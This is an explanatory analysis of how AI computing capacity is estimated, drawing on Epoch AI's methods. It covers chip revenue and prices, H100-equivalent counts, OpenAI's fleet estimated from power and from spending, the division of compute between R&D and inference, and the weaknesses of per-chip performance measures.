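Nvidia's data center division took in $115.3 billion that year. Of this, $102.3 billion was "Compute" and the rest was networking, such as the cables and switches that connect chips. The Compute figure includes some software and cloud services, worth about $2 billion in 2024. Epoch AI assumes hardware makes up 95% to 99% of Compute revenue. The midpoint, 97%, gives $99.2 billion in hardware revenue.

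The next step is to divide that money among chip types, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls. Nvidia mainly sold three kinds of chip that year. The first is the standard Hopper line, made up of the H100 and the H200, which has more memory. The second is the H20, a much slower Hopper chip that Nvidia designed to meet export controls on sales to China, which accounted for about 13% of revenue. The third is Blackwell, the next generation, which brought in about $11 billion in the last quarter of the year. The remaining revenue is counted as H100 and H200 sales.

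Dividing each amount by an average price gives the number of chips, and multiplying by each chip's speed relative to the H100 gives H100e. The prices here are midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges:

| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 1.00 | 2.67 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 2.53 | 0.75 million |
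| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | | 4.02 million | | 3.58 million |

Epoch AI samples each uncertain input from a range instead of using midpoints. Its quarterly medians for Hopper in calendar 2024 also add up to about 2.67 million chips.

Nvidia publishes no price list. The best evidence for Hopper prices comes from its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion. That works out to $25,000 each, though both totals look rounded. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported prices of $20,000 to $23,000 in September 2024, while CNBC had cited analysts' estimates of $25,000 to $40,000 that March. These figures differ partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. In one cost breakdown, an eight-chip H100 server sold for about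 38% more than the chips alone.

An analyst who divides all of Nvidia's revenue by the price of a bare chip will therefore count too many chips. Epoch AI thinks the overcount is modest because other companies assemble most of the servers, and it widens its price ranges to allow for it. Most Blackwell chips come in racks of 72, and dividing the estimated price of a rack by 72 gives $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. Using that whole amount would give too few chips, because part of it pays for networking equipment, which Nvidia books separately.

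The assumed chip price affects the estimate most. Epoch AI's price range for Hopper in 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000, and going from the low end to the high end reduces the total in the example from 3.9 million H100e to 3.3 million. The allowance for software and cloud services changes the total by only about 2% either way.

The estimate also depends on how revenue is divided among chip types, because a dollar buys more computing capacity with some chips than with others. A billion dollars bought about 35,000 H100e of Hopper chips, 68,000 of Blackwell or 12,000 of H20. Attributing $5 billion of revenue to Blackwell instead of Hopper would raise the total by about 160,000 H100e, or 5%. The error could be larger in a quarter when Nvidia is switching generations.

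If Nvidia regularly published unit counts by generation, most of the uncertainty about price and mix would be removed. Huang has given such a count once, and Epoch AI's model estimates were within about 15% of it for each generation. Epoch AI considered that count when setting its Hopper prices, so the agreement is not a fully independent check on the model.

### Google: a price built from costs

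Google designs its AI chips, called TPUs, largely for its own use, and through 2025 they had no ordinary market price. Google buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and orders production from the manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending on TPUs from Broadcom's revenue.

Broadcom reported almost exactly $20 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in its fiscal 2025. Its executives said that custom AI chips made up about 65% of AI revenue in one quarter, and networking the rest. If that share held all year, custom chips brought in about $13 billion. Google probably accounted for about 90% of that, or $12 billion. The 2024 estimate for Google has slightly firmer support, because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board, so Meta had to disclose that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom. Subtracting that from Broadcom's custom-chip revenue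 leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

Epoch AI builds the price from the cost of production. It adds up the processor itself, its high-bandwidth memory, the advanced packaging that joins them, and parts such as the circuit board and power delivery. Then it allows for Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs:

price = production cost / (1 − margin)

The TPU v7 costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make. Epoch AI considers a margin of 50% to 65% plausible, based on executives' remarks and analysts' estimates. At a cost of $5,000, that range implies a price of $10,000 to $14,300. Epoch AI's median estimate of the price is $12,000, and outside estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000.

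The mix of TPU generations has an even larger effect on computing capacity. At Epoch AI's median prices, $1 billion buys about 167,000 TPU v5p chips (77,000 H100e) or 244,000 of the newer v6e (226,000 H100e). Google does not publish the mix, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with industry experts to estimate it. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its model to assume faster switches to new generations and slightly lower margins. According to its *Changelog*, these changes raised the estimated capacity of Google's TPUs by 36% but the number of chips by only 5%. A count by generation from Google or Broadcom would improve the capacity estimate far more than a better estimate of what the chips cost.

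More recent shipments show the same effect. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts TPU shipments at about 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026. The number of chips rose 65% from the previous quarter, but their total capacity doubled to about 2 million H100e because the newer chips were faster.

Google's share of Broadcom's revenue is also becoming harder to estimate. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has started shipping chips for OpenAI, and Broadcom also planned to sell TPUs directly to other companies in 2026. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* gives AI semiconductor revenue of $16.7 billion for one quarter of 2026. If custom chips were still 65% of that, an error of 10 percentage points in Google's share of custom chip revenue would change the estimate of its spending by about $1.1 billion. At $12,000 per chip, that is about 90,000 chips,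 or 210,000 H100e.

### Huawei and the smaller designers

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and instead combines other analysts' published estimates of chip volumes, which differ widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 Ascend 910B chips and 653,000 of the faster 910C. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department gave a total of 200,000, but it may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

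Epoch AI settled on about 200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the 910C, favoring SemiAnalysis's figures mainly because they are much more detailed than the others. That comes to 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The interval looks too narrow, because Bernstein's volumes at the same chip speeds come to about 400,000 H100e, which falls below it. Epoch AI calls its intervals for Huawei's unit counts "relatively unprincipled" and says not to take them too literally.

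The choice of analyst affects the Huawei estimate most, so another estimate made from the same reports would not help much. Figures from Huawei's suppliers could help if they showed how many processors and how much memory the company obtained. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components covers such evidence for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, but not for Huawei.

Some designers disclose unit counts, so their chips can be estimated without knowing prices. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place, equal to about 920,000 H100e. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company, reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI used the company's revenue by segment to exclude about 7,200 small chips meant for devices outside data centers. The remaining 110,000 equal roughly 29,000 H100e.

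AMD's case is closer to Nvidia's, but AMD discloses less. It said that its AI chip revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, but it usually reports this revenue in the same division as sales of ordinary server processors. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI could only estimate that AI chips made up 25% to 40% of the division's sales, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion.

### How many chips the world has

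Epoch AI estimates that the designers together sold about 20 million H100e through 2025, more than half of them in 2025. Nvidia sold over 13 million of these. In its first edition, in January 2026, Epoch AI had estimated the stock at more than 15 million.

The estimate leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, as well as AI chips from Intel and several startups. Epoch AI thinks these together are probably less than 10% of the world's capacity. The estimate also includes retired chips, but they are a small part of the stock because sales have grown so fast.

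Sales since then have probably doubled the total. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 that add up to about 4.5 million H100e, including 2.96 million from Nvidia and 976,000 from Google. If quarterly sales kept growing at their recent pace of about 2.5-fold a year, designers sold another 22 million H100e in the first three quarters of 2026, which would have brought the total to about 42 million by the end of September.

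That is an extrapolation, but Google's shipments fit it well. At that pace, its quarterly shipments would have grown from 976,000 H100e to 1.94 million by the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates about 2 million for that quarter. Nvidia matters more to the total, and its sales may have grown more slowly while customers waited for its next-generation Rubin chips.

Totals can also differ because some count chips sold and others count chips in use. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis from June 2026, uses 20.2 million H100e as the world's capacity at the end of March. That is barely more than chip designers had sold by the end of December, as we would expect if chips took about three months to install.

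### From chips sold to capacity a company can use

Analysts can easily assign Google's and Amazon's own chips to owners, since nearly all of them have stayed with the company that designed them. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because analysts need to work out who bought them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers account for roughly half of its data center revenue, then divides that half among them using analysts' estimates.

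Bloomberg's analysts, for example, estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025. Data centers made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI assumes that Microsoft bought only data center products, which makes its share of data center revenue about 21%. In the fiscal 2025 example, 21% of the chips sold outside China is about 720,000 H100e. Large buyers get discounts, and if Microsoft paid 10% less than the average customer, the same money bought about 800,000 H100e.

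Capital spending provides a check on these shares. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending that year, even though Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%. Oracle's share is less certain because few analysts have estimated it. Epoch AI uses 7% to 8% for 2025, partly because Oracle leases its data center buildings and spends most of its capital on equipment.

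Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including chips they designed themselves. Dividing a total among owners can create further errors. For a time, Epoch AI counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other". Correcting this in April 2026 removed about 1 million H100e, or 5% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the ownership data.

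Epoch AI estimates that chips are installed half a quarter to two quarters after they are sold, with a median of about one quarter. This lag affects which chips a company has installed as well as how many. If the lag was half a quarter, chips that went live at the start of May 2025 were mostly Blackwell, because Blackwell made up nearly 70% of Nvidia's compute sales when it sold them. If the lag was two quarters, Nvidia sold them in November 2024, when Blackwell sales were only starting, and most would have been Hopper.

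Many owners rent their chips out. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data center owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Cloud companies don't publish how much capacity each customer gets, so ownership shares are little help in estimating the compute available to a developer that rents, such as OpenAI.

The largest developers together use a minority of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, less than a third of the total sold by then.

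### OpenAI's capacity from power

How many chips OpenAI's 1.9 GW represents depends on which equipment the figure includes. The table shows what it would mean for a fleet made up only of H100s:

| Equipment included | Watts per H100 | H100s in 1.9 GW |
|---|---|---|
| The chip alone, at its rated maximum | 700 | 2.7 million |
| Its share of a server | 1,275 | 1.5 million |
| All computing equipment | about 1,450 | 1.3 million |
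| The whole facility, with cooling | about 2,000 | 1.0 million |

Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power, the power used by all computing equipment, and a 10% chance that it meant the power used by the whole facility. The technology industry more commonly quotes IT power. To convert a server's power to IT power, Epoch AI multiplies by an overhead factor with a median of 1.14 and a 90% interval of 1.00 to 1.35. It also allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts (MW) either way and for possible error in OpenAI's internal figure. The median after these adjustments is 1,950 MW.

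Converting that power into computing capacity requires an estimate of the chip mix. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year matched Nvidia's sales mix, allowing for the installation lag, and stayed in the fleet. This gives about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip at the end of 2025. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts of IT power. A Blackwell chip in a GB200 system needs about 2,090 watts but has 2.53 times the H100's rated speed. Together, 1.48 Hopper chips and one Blackwell chip draw 4,240 watts and provide 4.01 H100e, or about 945 H100e per MW.

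At that rate, 1,950 MW would supply about 680,000 Hopper chips and 460,000 Blackwell chips, together equal to 1.84 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model gives a lower median of 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The model also includes older A100 chips, which provide only about 340 H100e per MW.

As the fleet has moved to newer chips, each megawatt has come to provide more computing capacity:

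| End of year | Disclosed power | Median estimate | H100e per disclosed MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 384,000 H100e | 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million H100e | 917 |

An analyst who assumed that OpenAI's capacity had grown only as fast as its power would have missed much of the increase.

The largest error could come from misinterpreting what OpenAI meant by "power". If it meant power for the whole facility, the estimate would fall to between 1.0 and 1.6 million H100e. If it meant IT power, the largest uncertainties are the installation lag and the server overhead, each of which could move the estimate by about 15% in either direction. OpenAI could resolve the first question by stating which kind of power it meant, and most of the uncertainty about the lag by disclosing how many Blackwell chips it was using on a given date.

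### OpenAI's capacity from spending

OpenAI's cloud bills provide a second estimate, independent of its power figures. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. These are full-year totals, and a company whose fleet is growing quickly spends much more in December than in January. So the analyst first has to estimate the annualized rate of spending at year-end.

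The simplest assumption is smooth exponential growth. If spending grows by a factor r from one year to the next, then:

spending rate at year-end = annual total × (r × ln r) / (r − 1)

Here r is 16.3 / 6.8, or about 2.4, and the formula gives an annual rate of about $24.5 billion at the end of 2025. Dividing that rate by the 8,760 hours in a year and by the hourly price of an H100e gives the fleet size. Epoch AI's version of this method gives a median of 1.64 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. At a rate of $24.5 billion, the median implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. This price is approximate because Epoch AI may draw the spending curve differently.

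The result is 6% below the estimate from power. Both intervals are wide, so the close match is partly luck, but the spending figures make some readings of OpenAI's power figure less likely. If the fleet had been only 1.0 million H100e, OpenAI would have been paying about $2.80 an hour per H100e. One-year rentals of H100s had fallen from about $3 in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024, and a customer of OpenAI's size should pay less than that. It is harder to use spending to rule out the possibility that the power figure covers whole facilities with modest overhead, which would give a fleet of 1.4 or 1.5 million.

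The two methods differ more for the end of 2024:

| End of year | From power (90% interval) | From spending (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

For 2024, the estimate from spending is 32% higher than the estimate from power. OpenAI's capacity therefore seems to have grown 4.5-fold in 2025 when estimated from power, but only 3.2-fold when estimated from spending.

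Rounding explains a little of the gap, since 50 MW is about 8% of a 600 MW fleet but less than 3% of a 1.9 GW one. The timing of spending could explain some more. On the smooth curve, OpenAI was spending at an annual rate of about $10.2 billion at the end of 2024, which implies a price of about $2.30 per H100e-hour if it had the estimated 506,000 H100e. If most of the growth in 2025 came late in the year, the rate at the end of 2024 would have been lower. But at the same price, 384,000 H100e would require a rate of $7.7 billion, only 14% above the 2024 average, even though OpenAI's power tripled that year.

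A higher price could also explain the gap. At $10.2 billion a year, 384,000 H100e would cost about $3.00 an hour each. That is high for late 2024 but about the market rate of 2023, and OpenAI may still have been paying for chips under older contracts. It also had more A100s then, which cost about a third more to buy than H100s for the same rated speed. Some of the reported spending may have gone on storage and other services, which would make the price per chip-hour look higher than it was.

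Epoch AI prefers the power-based estimate for both years because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at the date in question, whereas the spending method requires inferring it from annual totals. This preference seems right, particularly for 2024.

In the spending method, the estimate for the end of 2025 depends most on the hourly price. A price of $1.50 gives 1.9 million H100e, and $2.00 gives 1.4 million. The shape of the spending curve has a smaller effect. If spending had risen in a straight line from $10.2 billion, it would have reached $22.4 billion by the end of the year, and the estimate would be only 8% lower. Quarterly or half-yearly accounts, like the half-year figures in Anthropic's prospectus, would reduce the uncertainty about the timing of spending. Narrowing the price range would require contract terms, or a bill and a chip count for the same period.

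The same arithmetic can give a rough forecast from a budget. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If OpenAI spent it all on renting chips at $1.70 per H100e-hour, it could rent an average of 3.4 million H100e over the year, about twice the fleet at the end of 2025. If newer chips brought the price down to $1.40, the same budget would pay for 4.1 million.

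## Dividing computing capacity between research, training and inference

A developer can use the same chip to serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments overnight, so a count of its chips does not show how they are used. OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, and it could have used most of that capacity for research or most of it for answering users. Analysts estimate the split in two main ways. They divide a company's capacity in proportion to its reported spending on each activity, or they start from the number of tokens its models process and calculate how many chips that takes.

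### Dividing by spending

OpenAI spent about $8 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2025, roughly half of its compute bill. Epoch AI applies that share to OpenAI's capacity and gets about 900,000 H100e for R&D. The share was higher in 2024, when OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, nearly three-quarters of the $6.8 billion it reportedly paid for cloud compute.

This method assumes that a dollar buys as much capacity for research as for inference. That is reasonable within OpenAI, which rents similar chips for both, but a dollar may buy different amounts of capacity at different companies. Google DeepMind mostly uses Google's own TPUs and pays no profit margin to an outside cloud company, so Epoch AI thinks DeepMind may pay less than $1 per H100e-hour. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's spending that OpenAI pays about $1.70. If both estimates are right, the same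 research budget would buy DeepMind at least 70% more capacity than OpenAI.

R&D also covers much more than training the models that a company releases. Denain and Wu compared three developers' spending on R&D compute with the cost of their final training runs:

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
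| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Besides training the models they released, AI companies used compute for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released. OpenAI's final training runs cost about $500 million, or 7% of its compute bill for 2024. Adding up the training compute of a company's released models would therefore miss most of the compute it used.

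MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, but they did not give the cost of each training run. Denain and Wu estimated those costs from the models' training compute. They allowed a quarter between the spending and a model's release, and used this formula:

cost = training compute / (rated speed × utilization × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

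A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H800 chips would cost about $2.5 million at 25% utilization and a price of $2.25 per chip-hour. With utilization between 15% and 35% and a price between $1.50 and $3.00, the same run could have cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%. That figure is too low, because the calculation excludes Hailuo's training runs but still includes the research for them in the total. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its reported spending covers computing services from other companies but not hardware that Z.ai owns.

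Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs, since they can learn from the leaders' experiments. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not. The differences between companies are weak evidence either way, because the sample has only three companies and the errors are large. The evidence is much stronger that most R&D compute goes to something other than final runs.

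The final training runs' share of spending also differs from their share of the operations performed, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Jobs fail, and chips sit idle between jobs. Suppose final runs take 10% of R&D spending and achieve 35% utilization, while everything else achieves 15%. Final runs would then account for 21% of the operations.

The division between R&D and serving customers also differs from the division between training and inference. Developers run trained models to produce synthetic data and to generate attempted solutions during reinforcement learning, and they count both as R&D. If a third of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025 went to such work, inference took two-thirds of its total compute, not just the half used to serve customers.

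OpenAI's accounts probably leave out the capacity that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity is at most a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Including that much would raise inference from 50% to 60% of the total. Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the compute that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve its models, which Epoch AI estimates was about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. To compare the two developers, an analyst would have to include such capacity for both or leave it out for both.

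Anthropic seems to use a smaller share of its compute to serve customers than OpenAI does. If the cost of serving customers reported in Anthropic's prospectus is part of its compute and infrastructure expenses, it made up about 27% of those expenses in the first half of 2026.

### Laboratories inside Google and Meta

At Google and Meta, analysts first have to estimate how much of the company's compute goes to its AI laboratory at all. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's AI compute served its cloud business in 2025. DeepMind's models use part of that half, because business customers reach Gemini, Google's main family of models, through Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

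0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Google had about 3.42 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025, of which DeepMind had an estimated 1.58 million. This estimate depends on two guesses with wide ranges, which put DeepMind's share between 32% and 67%.

SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind used 40% of all Google's compute for training alone. That is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement. Training falls outside the half that goes to cloud, so only about 10% of Google's compute would remain for its consumer chatbot, search, advertising and everything else.

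Meta Superintelligence Labs shares Meta's chips with recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, not to generative AI. The laboratory's share of the chips could still exceed 50%, because capital spending also pays for things unrelated to AI. Suppose that AI took 70% of the total and the core business took 51%. The 30% unrelated to AI all belongs to the core business, which leaves 21% for recommenders. Recommenders would then account for 30% of the AI spending, and generative AI for 70%.

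Other evidence is just as imprecise. Commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed that recommenders used 50% to 60% of Meta's chips, and SemiAnalysis attributed to Meta's laboratory about half of the compute the company added that year. Epoch AI puts the laboratory's share at 33% to 80%, with a median of just over 50%, and calls the range "vibe-sy". Meta had about 1.72 million H100e running at the end of 2025, so the laboratory could have had between 570,000 and 1.38 million. The uncertainty in this share is larger than the uncertainty in Meta's total number of chips.

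Epoch AI had a firmer lower limit for 2024 because Meta said it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models. That cluster was about 15% of Meta's AI compute at the time. The laboratory very likely had more than that one cluster, and Epoch AI estimates its share at 25% to 80%. Meta has not published the actual percentage for either year.

### Counting tokens

Estimates from tokens don't depend on a company's accounts. Running a trained model takes only the forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Attention adds operations that grow with the length of the text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives this formula for them:

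attention FLOP per token = 2 × (dₖ + dᵥ) × context length × heads × layers

The context is the preceding text available to the model. Each layer contains several attention heads, which compare the current token with earlier ones, and dₖ and dᵥ are the lengths of the lists of numbers that each head uses to do so. In a model with 32 billion active parameters, 60 layers, 64 heads per layer and lists of 128 numbers, the parameters require 64 billion FLOP per token. Attention adds about 16 billion at a context of 8,000 tokens and about 250 billion at 128,000 tokens. An analyst can ignore attention for short chatbot questions, but not for software agents that work through long documents or large amounts of code.

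Google said in the spring of 2026 that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its products, or about 3 quadrillion a month. Epoch AI thinks the figure very likely includes both input and output tokens, and assumes eight input tokens for each output token.

The models may not have had to process all of those tokens afresh. When a request begins with text that a model has already read, such as the earlier part of a conversation, the company can keep the intermediate results in a cache and skip most of the arithmetic. Leaving out attention, the capacity required is:

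H100e = tokens processed afresh per second × 2 × active parameters / (1.979×10¹⁵ × utilization)

Google does not say which models handle its tokens, how much input comes from a cache or what utilization its chips achieve. Here is the result under three sets of assumptions:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 5 billion | 20 billion | 100 billion |
| Input read from a cache | 80% | 50% | None |
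| Utilization, at 8-bit speed | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| Capacity required | 4,400 H100e | 90,000 H100e | 2.4 million H100e |

The high estimate is about 550 times the low one. The low estimate is about 0.1% of the capacity Google had running at the end of 2025, and the high estimate is about 70%. The three assumptions are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once, but uncertainty about model size alone makes the estimate unreliable. Changing only that assumption in the middle case gives a range of 22,000 to 450,000 H100e.

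The assumptions are plausible. Many of Google's tokens probably come from short summaries of search results, which a small model can write. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of input comes from a cache when people use AI for coding. Denain and Wu's main range for utilization in reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating text, comes to 2.5% to 10% of the 8-bit speed.

Model choice matters just as much in forecasts. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models, or almost 2 billion on cheaper ones.

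An analyst can get a narrower estimate by picking a known model and using its measured speed. Epoch AI estimated how fast 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could serve Kimi K2.6, an open model with 32 billion active parameters, and adjusted the result to match real tests. With 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request, the chips could generate about 20 billion tokens per second. Google would generate about 130 million per second at the same ratio, so it would need 0.7% of the chips, or 57,000 H100e. With 128,000 tokens of input per request, it would need about 160,000 H100e.

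These figures look too low when applied to the whole world. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, estimated that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second. By the same calculation, that would take only 240,000 to 670,000 H100e, but OpenAI alone probably had about 870,000 H100e for inference at the end of 2025.

Larger models probably explain some of the gap. Epoch AI guesses from prices that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6. Companies also keep spare chips for busy hours, whereas benchmarks run at full load with settings chosen for speed. The estimate of the world's tokens may also be too low. An analyst should therefore treat a token estimate based on benchmark speeds as a lower limit on capacity.

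Growth in tokens is also a poor guide to growth in compute. Google's token total has been growing about tenfold a year. But according to Stewart, the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, partly because smaller models can now do what only large ones could before. If Google moved much of its traffic to smaller models, its tokens could have grown far faster than the compute it used to process them.

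### Energy per query

A third method starts from the energy each query uses. Suppose a company says a typical query to its chatbot uses 0.3 watt-hours and the chatbot answers 3 billion queries a day. That is 900 megawatt-hours a day, or an average of 37.5 MW. At 945 H100e per MW, the figure for OpenAI's mix of Hopper and Blackwell chips, the service needs about 35,000 H100e. That is only 4% of what OpenAI probably used for inference at the end of 2025.

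An estimate based on a "typical" query may be too low, because "typical" often refers to the median. If 5% of queries are long agent tasks that use 100 times as much energy as the others, the median is still 0.3 watt-hours but the average is 1.8, and using the average raises the estimate sixfold.

The estimate also depends on what the company counts as energy use. A figure for the chip alone leaves out the rest of the server, cooling and idle machines. Dividing average power use by the maximum power per chip also undercounts the chips. The figure of 945 H100e per MW assumes that the equipment draws its maximum power, so if chips average 60% of that, the company needs two-thirds more of them than the calculation suggests.

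People who repeat a figure for energy per query tend to leave out what was measured. A measurement of one model's text answers becomes the energy use of "an AI query", and someone then multiplies it by a total that includes images, video or one-line search summaries. Estimating from energy per query is weaker than counting tokens because a single figure doesn't separate the effects of model size, answer length and hardware efficiency. It is still useful for checking claims about a particular service's electricity use if the company says exactly what it measured.

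### Why rated speed misjudges inference

All three methods express their results in H100e, which counts only arithmetic speed. In inference, memory often matters more.

A model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the whole input, processing many tokens in parallel, and then writes its answer one token at a time. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) gives a formula for how much arithmetic a chip does for each number it moves to or from memory:

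operations per number moved = 2mdL / (md + dL + mL)

Here m and d are the dimensions of a table of parameters, and L is the number of tokens the chip processes together. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192, the chip can do about 5,400 operations per number moved when it reads 8,000 tokens of input, but only 2 when it writes a single token. At 2 operations per number, a faster processor makes almost no difference, because the memory can't supply numbers quickly enough.

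Companies get around this by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads the parameters once and uses them for everyone. Epoch AI modeled a rack of 72 Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6, again with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. For a batch of B users, the arithmetic takes about 1.5 × B milliseconds and moving the data takes about 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds. The two times are equal at about 870 users. With fewer users, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic and limits the speed.

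Memory also limits how many users can share a rack, because the chips have to store intermediate results for every conversation. When Epoch AI compared its model with 111 real tests of a closely related version of Kimi, the model overestimated throughput fivefold on average. The model fit the tests best when it assumed that chips achieved 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory speed, though the second figure also reflects delays in communication between chips.

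Agents put even more demand on memory, because each step of a task adds a little text to a long history. SemiAnalysis calls agentic inference "inherently a systems problem". The operator has to store each conversation's history, move it between machines and send the next request to a machine that already holds it, all of which depend little on how fast a chip can multiply.

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an alternative to H100e called the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at the same time. The Russian trade article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes each request as having 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. On this measure, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, equals eight of the older H200s, although its rated 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times as high.

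This is why, in the year to the second quarter of 2026, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold on the index (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) but only 2.6-fold in 8-bit terms. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up half of the 8-bit capacity but about 73% of the capacity for agents.

The index is calculated from hardware specifications and ignores differences in software. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. The growth rate is unaffected if the index overestimates every chip by the same factor, but it could be too high if the error is larger for new chips, whose software is less mature. Halving only the Blackwell contribution would reduce the growth from 4.6-fold to no less than 2.9-fold, still faster than the growth in 8-bit capacity.

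Part of the difference also comes from a single change of chip generation. In Epoch AI's model, the move from the H200 to the GB300 brings an eightfold gain per chip, while the next move, to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, brings a 2.2-fold gain. Extending the 4.6-fold growth into later years assumes another jump as large as the one to the GB300.

### The limits of any single unit

The index is a better measure than 8-bit speed for one kind of work, but both reduce a chip's value to a single number. That value depends on the chip's arithmetic speed, the size and speed of its memory, its links to other chips and its software. Combining these into one number requires weighting them, and the right weights depend on the workload.

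Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, has proposed a different measure. It replays recorded sessions of coding agents on real hardware and counts how many agents the system can support at an acceptable speed, usually per megawatt of measured power. Nvidia has published results from this test, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They differ greatly from the other measures:

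| Measure | One GB300 compared with one H200 |
|---|---|
| Rated 8-bit speed | 2.5 times |
| Inference Performance Index | 8 times |
| Agents per megawatt | 24 times |
| Agents per chip | 41 times |

Nvidia has an interest in showing that its newer chips are better and can choose which results to publish. Still, a large gap is plausible for a model of this kind. If the model's parameters take up most of the memory in a group of H200s, little space remains for the agents' histories, so the group can run far fewer agents. The older chips would probably do much better with a smaller model.

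Anyone can calculate H100e from published specifications, and it doesn't change with each new model or software release. It is a reasonable unit for training and for tracking the total stock of chips. For inference, analysts need a measure based on a stated workload and should not apply the result to a different workload.

The choice of unit can change how a company's capacity appears to be divided. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 H200s for research and 100,000 GB300s for inference. Inference then accounts for 50% of its chips, 72% of its capacity measured in H100 equivalents, and 89% measured by the Inference Performance Index.

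## Putting error ranges on estimates, totals and rankings

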